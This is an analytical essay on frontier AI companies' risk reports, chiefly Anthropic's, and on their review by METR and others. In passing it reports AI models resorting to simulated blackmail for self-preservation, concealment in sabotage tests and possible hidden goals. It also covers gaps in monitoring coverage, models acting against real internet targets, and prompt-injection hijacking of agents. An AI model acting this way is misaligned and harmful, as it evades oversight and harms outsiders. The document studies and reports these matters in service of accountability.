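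METR reviewed two chapters of the August report in the autumn (see section 5). Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the chapter on misalignment using only the company's internal version of the report, while the team that examined automated research had much more access. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

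In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic disclosed that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and saw only its public version. If Anthropic concludes that its models have met the threshold, they become "highly capable" under its policy, and the next risk report on them will require an external review if it is heavily redacted.

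## Why were these reports separated from system cards?

Anthropic's reasons for writing separate reports have changed as the reports have. In October 2024 it wanted better material for the executives who decide on releases, and by 2026 it wanted to give the public an account of the risk from all its models. The table lists its stated reasons.

| Date | Document | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
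| October 2024 | Capability and safeguards reports | Decision makers get a fuller picture of the risk, and feedback is easier to collect |
| May 2025 | Report on activating the ASL-3 protections | To share its progress and contribute to public and industry discussion |
| October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage | To practise for a future duty, find gaps in its protections and try out outside review |
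| February 2026 | Risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Ruling out the AI R&D-4 threshold had become increasingly difficult |
| February 2026 | Company-wide risk reports | To "quantify risk across all our deployed models" |

"Quantify" is a loose description of ratings such as "very low". More importantly, these reasons explain why the companies wrote the reports, but not why the material could not go into a system card. Google comes closest to an explanation when it promises "full results" in its safety reports and summaries in its cards, but it describes how the material is divided without saying why. The rest has to be inferred from what the companies did and when.

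### Records for a decision

In Anthropic's policy, system cards and capability reports had different purposes from the start. The policy listed publishing a card, along with the usage policy, among the basic ASL-2 protections, because users who know what a model is for are less likely to misuse it. A capability report was a step in an internal decision about release (see section 2).

Anthropic created the capability report as a new document for insiders rather than taking it out of the system card, which went on reporting test results to everyone else. The history fits this account, since the board and the Trust received the evaluations report on Claude 3 Opus before the public did, and the safeguards report on Claude Opus 4 was also an edited internal document.

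This is the best explanation of why the first reports existed. It explains less well why Anthropic published some of them, such as the safeguards report on misuse, and not others. It doesn't explain the pilot report on sabotage at all, since no decision depended on that report.

### A description and an argument

A system card can state what share of known attacks a set of classifiers blocked. To judge whether that is good enough, a reader needs to know who the attackers are, how much help they need, how often they can try again and how quickly the company would notice. A safeguards report has to connect these points in an argument about whether the safeguards are good enough, and that argument can be wrong.

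Anthropic itself drew this distinction in May 2025. Its activation report lists the new protections and matches them to the requirements, then refers readers to the safeguards report for a fuller discussion of whether they are sufficient. GovAI makes a similar distinction between system cards and the 2026 risk reports. Both describe threats, test results and protections, but a risk report must also assess the overall risk, compare it with the risk from competitors' models, and explain why the company is going ahead. In early 2026, GovAI thought no other frontier company explained such decisions in a structured way.

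But a system card can contain an argument too. The Claude Opus 4 card explains over several pages why Anthropic thought the model was well below the CBRN-4 threshold. Length was hardly an obstacle either, because the safeguards report was only about a fifth as long as the card. The difference between describing and arguing explains why staff had to write something new, but not why they needed a separate document.

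GovAI reports another justification for the 2026 rewrite, this one relevant to the format. Under the old policy, concluding that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive protections or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to conclude that. A risk report usually triggers no such measures, which makes it easier to be candid. When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, it got some bad press but did not have to hold back a model.

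The drawback GovAI expects is that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while defending a release would get a much weaker reaction than a pause, or than a release that broke a promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that he expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. Zvi Mowshowitz was one of them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he identified flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle and argued that the change broke promises people had relied on.

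### Subjects that outlast a model

The ASL-3 protections were less tied to Claude Opus 4 than its training was. Testers had already attacked the classifiers on an older model, and executives had to re-approve the protections every year, whether or not there was a new model. That makes a card for one release an awkward place to describe them. OpenAI likewise allowed one Safeguards Report to cover many releases.

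The case for a separate report is even stronger when it covers a whole company. The missing classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms affected many models for eleven months (see section 6), so no single system card was the natural place to disclose the problem. Anthropic also uses strong models internally that it never releases, and these get no card.

However, every capability report covers a single model, as do Google's reports on Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon.

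### Time to write and review

Anthropic explained in May 2025 that determining a model's status takes longer as models get closer to a threshold, and it launched Opus 4 without having determined that model's status. It had already allowed more time between assessments. Under its 2023 policy, accumulated improvements to a model triggered a new full assessment every three months. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months because teams were spending their time on frequent tests instead of better ones.

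A launch date creates the same pressure. The pilot report took about six months, and in that time METR's questions exposed a mistake in it (see section 5). If the report had been part of the system card, Anthropic would have had to delay the model's release or publish the report with the mistake in it.

A separate timetable is a strong reason to publish the pilot and the company-wide reports as separate documents. It does not explain the May 2025 reports, which came out on the same day as the card, or Google's Gemini 3 Pro report, which appeared in the month of release. Being able to change a report later is also a weak reason to separate it, because developers correct cards too.

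### Cutting out secrets

The need for redactions doesn't seem to explain the separation. Most of Anthropic's reports have them, but developers also keep secrets out of system cards, as Anthropic did with some of the biological and nuclear results for Opus 4.

A system card is written for the public, so its authors can leave sensitive material out. Anthropic first writes a risk report in full for insiders and then has to cut it for publication. Readers can see that something is missing, and an outside reviewer with the full text can judge whether it matters, as METR did for the pilot. Redactions therefore mostly result from writing for insiders first, and are not an independent reason for a separate report.

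### Legal duties

Three sets of rules now call for companies to report on severe risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives developers of the most advanced general-purpose models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* are binding laws. Their full duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Both laws concern the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

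| Rules | What the developer reports | Who receives it | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A Safety and Security Model Report for each model, or for several related models | The EU's AI Office gets the full text; the public gets a summary where necessary | Final text July 2025; the Act's rules on these models apply from August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments for each new model | The public | Signed September 2025; in force since January 2026 |
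| SB 53 | Summaries of assessments of the risk from internal use, normally every three months | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | As above |
| RAISE Act | Nearly the same two sets of summaries | The public, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026; in force from January 2027 |

The dates come from the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

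The EU document is the most demanding. The developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports from outside evaluators. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months and list the changes. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim version with the justification straight away.

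Model Reports under the EU Code of Practice are closer to Anthropic's risk reports than to system cards or model cards, which don't have to justify anything. However, the talk *The EU Code of Practice* described them as "basically system cards" for the AI Office, and AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* also compared them to model cards.

None of these rules can explain documents that Anthropic first required on 15 October 2024. The Code's first draft, published a month later, already included a separate "Safety and Security Report", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. Anthropic may have been anticipating rules of this kind. It wrote that its policy was in the spirit of "emerging government policy proposals in the UK, EU, and US" and helped it meet voluntary commitments from 2023 and 2024.

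Overall, though, the companies seem to have influenced lawmakers more than the reverse. In SB 53, the California Legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the Code's third draft with practices that leading companies had already adopted voluntarily.

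The law better explains some of the later documents. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, called a "Safety & Security Report", came out about two months after EU enforcement began. It covers CBRN, cyber, manipulation and loss of control, the four risks that the Code always requires companies to manage. Google probably wrote it with the Code in mind. Anthropic's three-to-six-month reporting cycle also matches the timetables in California and the EU, and GovAI thinks the company's risk reports contain broadly what both sets of rules expect.

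Even so, the rules don't require a separate public document. Both state laws accept information published inside a system card, and the Code asks for a public summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk. Google, for example, published no new report on Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, when the EU's rules already applied, and put the public results in the model's card.

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have also written compliance frameworks for their legal duties, separate from their voluntary policies, and calls the separation unnecessary. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the law. If that requirement covers only the compliance framework, the promises in a company's voluntary policy, including Anthropic's promise of regular risk reports, may not be legally enforceable. That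 would be a good reason for the companies to keep the two documents separate, though neither is known to have given it.

### Setting a standard, or looking good

Anthropic wrote in its 2025 policy that it aimed "to set a new industry standard" and hoped to inform regulators. A separate report with its own name is probably easier to copy than a chapter in a system card, and OpenAI adopted the same pair of reports within six months. GovAI counted 11 other companies that had adopted similar safety frameworks by early 2026.

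Fewer companies have adopted the public reports than the frameworks. OpenAI copied the internal documents but kept the public results in its cards. The April 2026 analysis of Google's framework noted that it still had nothing like Anthropic's risk reports. GovAI hoped that other companies would adopt the risk reports, but worried that some would copy the weaker commitments in Anthropic's new policy without the added transparency.

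The idea that the reports serve Anthropic's reputation is an inference, and it is hard to test because a reassuring report makes the company look safe and an embarrassing one makes it look honest. The choice of what to publish in May 2025 fits this motive. The published misuse report made a detailed and fairly persuasive case, while the unpublished security report would have had to address an awkward question about compliance. But the choice also fits the simpler explanation that security details help thieves.

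Some of the later disclosures are harder to explain as public relations. For example, Anthropic had little to gain from announcing the gap in its biological classifiers in August 2026. GovAI's criticism that the company is "grading its own homework" is more useful than speculation about motives, because it applies whatever the company's reasons for publishing.

### Developers that used the card

Companies that kept everything in the system card lost very little on the central finding about dangerous abilities, which suggests that separate reports were not essential for conveying it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the EU Code, defines its threshold for chemical and biological weapons by reference to three models for which the developers had adopted precautionary protections: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini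 2.5 Deep Think. METR cites a card for each model, even though Opus 4 also had two separate reports.

Outside evaluators can also work without a separate report. METR, for example, published its own evaluation of GPT-5. A single system card gives readers the capability tests and safeguards together, on release day if the company publishes it on time, though xAI published its Grok 4 card after releasing the model.

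These companies have not published a full argument that an outsider can critique in detail. METR has identified the weak steps in the reasoning of Anthropic's reports, and Anthropic has rewritten passages in response. A reviewer could do the same for a system card that contained a complete argument. However, OpenAI's cards don't show how its Safety Advisory Group reached its view, and the internal reports to that group are unpublished.

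System cards are also normally published only when a model launches. A company that publishes only cards can still announce a problem it discovers between releases, but it has no scheduled document where readers would expect to find it.

Google offers the fairest comparison of the two formats because it has used both within one model family. When it went back to the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, it dropped the hacking scores but gave more information on AI research (see section 4). The format matters, but less than how much the company is willing to write. Meta's and xAI's early documents were thin because the companies weren't willing to write more.

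### Do separate reports hide bad news?

A more suspicious explanation is that a second document lets a company put awkward findings where few people will look. The best evidence is Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, which omitted several awkward results that appeared in the framework report, including the outside testers' finding of deception (see section 4). The card is short, so it had room to mention them.

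Anthropic's reports also put important details in footnotes, which few readers of a 186-page report reach. Anthropic disclosed the limited scope of its first classifiers in a footnote in May 2025, and made one of its worst admissions about the contractor platforms in another in August 2026.

On the other hand, Anthropic put some of its most embarrassing findings about Opus 4, including the simulated blackmail, in the system card. Journalists also read the long reports. The Next Web's story about the missing classifiers and SiliconANGLE's about the unreleased Model 2 both came from the August report. Figures on how many people open each document would help settle the question, but the companies don't appear to have published any.

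A company can leave findings out of a card without publishing a separate report. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't mention the deception finding either, and that model had no report of its own. The criticism of the Gemini 3 Pro card is fair, but it was possible only because Google also published a longer report, which readers can compare with the card.

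## Who can read which version, and what can they do with it?

Anthropic prepares each risk report in several versions. Its executives, board, Long-Term Benefit Trust and at least 200 employees get the full text. Most other staff get a copy with light cuts, and everyone else gets an edited public version. The table gives the rules that have been in Anthropic's policy since July 2026.

| Reader | Version | What the reader can do |
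|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Full text, with comments from staff and any from outsiders | Approve the report and decide on release and further development |
| Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Full text, the executives' decision and the staff comments, after approval | Block the report only if the case relies heavily on competitors' risks; the Trust can also order an external review |
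| At least 200 employees | Full text | Object to the contents or the redactions, and report breaches of the policy |
| All regular-clearance staff (those with the ordinary level of access) | Text with minimal redactions | Report breaches of the policy |
| External reviewers | Full text, except what Anthropic cannot legally share | Publish a critique |
| Governments | No set version under the policy | Use whatever rights the law gives them, and test models by agreement |
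| The public | Redacted text, with each cut disclosed | Check the reasoning, criticise it and ask questions |

### Inside the company

The two executives make the decisions (see section 2), and everyone else can at most comment beforehand. The board and the Trust usually see a report after its approval, so they have more say over who else reads it than over its conclusions. The chief executive, the officer, the board and the Trust can each declare that the public version leaves out too much for an outsider to judge it. If the report covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research, that declaration makes an external review compulsory. The Trust can also order a review of any report, or of a single chapter. That review can be public or private, and a private one would inform only the trustees.

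Ordinary Anthropic employees see more of these reports than they did in 2025, but may see less than in the spring of 2026. Under the 2025 policy, they got summaries of capability and safeguards reports, while a smaller group got nearly complete versions. Anthropic shared more of its pilot sabotage report, which went in full to technical employees generally (Anthropic, 2025), and of its Claude Opus 4.6 report. In version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, it promised the full text to all regular-clearance staff. Since July, at least 200 employees have received the full text and the rest have received the lightly cut version.

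Anthropic's reason is that some information is both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. The restriction makes sense for security, but the passages that most employees no longer see may be among the most important for judging the risk. The policy also has no rule about who chooses the 200, so executives could choose the main internal audience for their own decision.

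Employees who think the company has broken its policy can report it, anonymously if they like, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not answer to that officer. Every quarter the board gets an account of these reports, including those Anthropic could not substantiate. In March 2026, Anthropic also published a procedure that lets staff ask informally whether something might be a breach. Employees with the full text can compare the versions, so they are well placed to notice a misleading redaction, but the executives, the board and the Trust decide whether a report is too heavily redacted.

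Outsiders rarely see what staff thought of a report, because the policy does not require Anthropic to publish their comments. However, according to The Next Web, Claude Mythos 5's review of the August 2026 report (see section 6) disclosed that the decision to raise the misalignment rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

### External reviewers and governments

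A required external review starts only after the executives have approved the report (see section 6), so it comes too late to affect their decision. Anthropic hopes to finish reviews before the board and the Trust see the report, and may later make this a rule. Anthropic can also divide a report among several reviewers, so no single outsider has to read all of it.

METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report shows how much a reviewer can learn beyond the full text. Anthropic gave METR the five passages it had cut, a draft of the internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR thought all five cuts were reasonable, although Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. The answers were at least as useful. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power. METR learned privately that the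 scan had failed on 4% of the environments and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. It then downgraded an objection from significant to minor.

Anthropic also told METR that its SHADE-Arena experiments on concealment (see section 5) had methodological problems. Opus 4.6 had probably done worse than its published score. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the report's other experiments.

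Anthropic disclosed some information to METR only in correspondence, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the company's report. In one case, METR withdrew an objection after Anthropic explained why the model had become more willing to help with safety research. The public review doesn't include the explanation, so readers can't judge it for themselves.

Reviewers have also changed what Anthropic does. METR's questions about the pilot report uncovered a factual error (see section 5). In February and March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Claude's work inside the company and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, some of which it has since fixed. Testing the monitoring directly is a stronger check than reading a description of it.

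The revisions make the public record harder to follow. In March, METR (2026) published two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report, the second covering a revision that Anthropic had not yet released (see section 6). In May, METR (2026) did the same for the chapter on automated research. Until each revision came out, readers who wanted to know whether an objection still held had to compare the two reviews without seeing the revised text.

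The policy's list of readers does not include governments. The EU's AI Office and California's emergency services office have legal rights to certain documents (see section 7), and Anthropic promises to share its analysis of the most worrying routes to novel weapons with policymakers. Otherwise, governments learn more from testing the models. Anthropic (2026) names the UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, and its American counterpart among its outside testers. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the August report, the British institute is better than Anthropic's other sources at finding new ways around Claude's biological safeguards.

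A government tester can even know more than the company. In late July 2026, the British institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its August report.

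### Short versions for customers and developers

Most people who use a model will never need a safeguards report. Google DeepMind describes its model cards as a source of "essential information". In the Gemini 3 Pro card, it hopes that more detail on training data, distribution and intended uses will help developers build responsibly, and it mentions no other kind of reader. The main risks it lists are jailbreaks and a possible decline in quality over long conversations, which someone building a chatbot needs to know about.

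Anthropic (2025) condenses each system card into a few pages on its Transparency Hub website. The page on Claude 4 starts with tests that matter to people who let the model operate a computer. For example, Opus 4 resisted 89% of attacks that hid malicious instructions in web pages or documents when it had extra safeguards, compared with 71% without them. The page also summarises the trial on planning a biological weapon, with the scores and margins of error for all three groups.

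The summary is more reassuring than the card in two places. It puts Claude Sonnet 4 below the "thresholds of concern" for biological weapons without mentioning the virology scores that cast doubt on this (see section 3). It also describes the simulated blackmail by Opus 4 only as "inappropriate self-preservation attempts". Both phrases are defensible, but someone who read only the Hub would not know that the Sonnet 4 decision was open to dispute, or what Opus 4 had done.

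### Following one claim through four documents

In May 2025, a reader checking the claim that Anthropic's protections against the misuse of its models for biological weapons are adequate would probably have started with the system card for Claude Opus 4. The card is most useful for explaining why the model needed the protections.

The reader can redo the central calculation from the planning trial (see section 3). If the internet group's true average were 22% instead of the measured 25%, a difference well within the margin of error, the uplift from Opus 4 would be nearly 2.9, above the line for acceptable risk. This supports Anthropic's decision not to treat the result as a pass. But the reader has to trust Deloitte's grading, and Anthropic kept some of its other thresholds and scores private.

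Anyone can compare the protections described in the next document, the activation report, with the policy's requirements and notice the gaps (see section 3), but they have to trust that each protection exists and is switched on.

The safeguards report gives the argument that the protections are good enough. Readers can check each step for weaknesses, and skilled readers can also attack the live model. So the claim about misuse is easier to test than the claim that thieves can't steal the weights, because nobody outside the company can legally try to steal them. But readers have to trust Anthropic's descriptions of its private tests and of the parts of the threat model it withheld.

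They also had to trust that the classifiers ran wherever people could access the models. On the human feedback platforms, the classifiers did not run for eleven months (see section 6). No reader could have learned this from the three May 2025 documents. The full text of the first company-wide risk report, in February 2026, would probably not have helped either, because Anthropic did not know about the gap. An auditor might have found it quickly by comparing total traffic with the traffic that reached the classifiers.

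The August 2026 report corrects the record, and a reader can check some of its reasoning against public facts. For example, Anthropic considers whether an attacker could hide instructions in a web page, take over an AI agent that belongs to a customer with an exemption from the classifiers, and put it to work on a weapon. It thinks this is extremely unlikely to give an attacker meaningful help. Criminals already have a strong financial reason to hijack agents for free computing, which is easier, and nobody is known to have done it on a large scale. This argument is reasonable but weaker against an attacker who needs to hijack only one agent for a few weeks.

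Readers still have to trust Anthropic's search of the contractors' transcripts and its estimate of how likely other gaps are. METR's published reviews of the 2026 reports cover sabotage and automated research, not biological weapons. The claim has also become more important now that Anthropic has written, in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers.

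### How outsiders have used the reports

Specialists have found weaknesses using only public evidence. MCNAIR examined Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the scarce experts needed to design a novel chemical or biological weapon. It found that most of the case depended on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts about the model's advice. Only three had given feedback on chemical weapons.

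Mowshowitz read the whole August report and found an inconsistency in its misalignment chapter. Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but in one of its eight claims it rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk cannot be lower than one of its parts. He thought better of Anthropic for disclosing so many embarrassing failures, but its arguments made him somewhat less confident that the risk was low, and he was inclined to call it "medium".

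He also pointed to new figures on a problem METR first exposed in the pilot, training pressure on a model's written reasoning (see section 5). Anthropic now estimates that it accidentally applied such pressure in 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security specialist's close reading of the report, focuses on how much of its models' internal work Anthropic monitors. One monitor checks 25% of the potentially harmful actions taken through the most common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools. According to the specialist, the cybersecurity incidents behind the higher misalignment rating all happened in this less-monitored traffic. The specialist also notes that Anthropic removed caveats about six of its ten listed controls on the model weights without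 indicating which six, so readers can't tell whether the caveats concern the most important controls or minor ones.

Journalists tend to pick a single finding. In February, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) led with the finding that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had sometimes knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in tests where they operated a computer. The finding was real and worth reporting, and Axios mentioned that Anthropic considered the overall risk low. But the headline presented a report about sabotage by the model itself as a warning about misuse by people.

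The Next Web said most coverage in August led with the misalignment rating, but it considered the missing biological classifiers more serious. SiliconANGLE led with the unreleased Model 2. It also divided the report's threat models into catastrophic harms and "smaller hazards", although the second threat model in each part of the report concerns either runaway AI research or novel weapons.

Readers' comments have also had some effect on the policy. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 after readers pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean two different things.

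Legislators have asked for more than the reports contain. On 10 August 2026, US Representative Greg Casar (2026) and other members of Congress wrote to Anthropic asking for the logs of the three incidents in which its models had broken into outside companies' systems. Anthropic replied two weeks later, and wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was analysing the incidents in depth.

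In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. Anthropic had not released the logs or disclosed how often models used inside the company had acted outside their permitted environment. Casar called Anthropic's claim that its normal safeguards would have prevented the incidents "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate". He asked for a full timeline, the results of the follow-up experiments and METR's complete findings, and pointed to OpenAI's technical report on its own incidents, published a week earlier.

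He also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that there had been only three such incidents. A fourth had happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August (see section 6). A risk report might not have answered his question, because Anthropic could report only the incidents it had found. But one member's letter cannot force a company to answer. The letter does not mention the August risk report, published 19 days earlier, so it is unclear whether his office had read it.

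### The cost of long documents

The three documents on Claude Opus 4 total about 170 pages. At two minutes a page, the August 2026 report alone takes more than six hours to read, and the system cards and METR's reviews add to that. Few customers, voters or legislators will read all of this, and some would not understand it.

Even experienced readers have trouble interpreting these reports. Mowshowitz apologised in advance for errors of interpretation, and Claude Opus caught one while he was editing. Anthropic had written that the weaknesses METR's employee found in its monitoring were less severe than those it already knew about. Mowshowitz had taken this as reassurance, but it meant that the company knew of worse weaknesses.

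The reports' length matters less if a few capable people read them and explain them to everyone else, and in August that happened within days. But nobody is required to do this, and people tend to write about the subjects they know. If The Next Web had followed the rest of the coverage, far fewer people would have heard about the classifier gap. Expert readers also need the detail, since MCNAIR could not have criticised the number of experts if Anthropic had left that number out.

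METR's executive summaries are probably the best short versions, because their writers have seen the full text and have less reason than Anthropic to make it sound reassuring. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report also includes tables that let a reader quickly find its verdict on each major claim, such as that it was "uncertain" whether the model could have hidden bad goals from the audit. But METR covers only some chapters, and its reviews can arrive late. The one on automated research came out more than two months after the February report.

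Each risk report has to review the previous one (see section 6), so someone who has read the previous report can start with that review.
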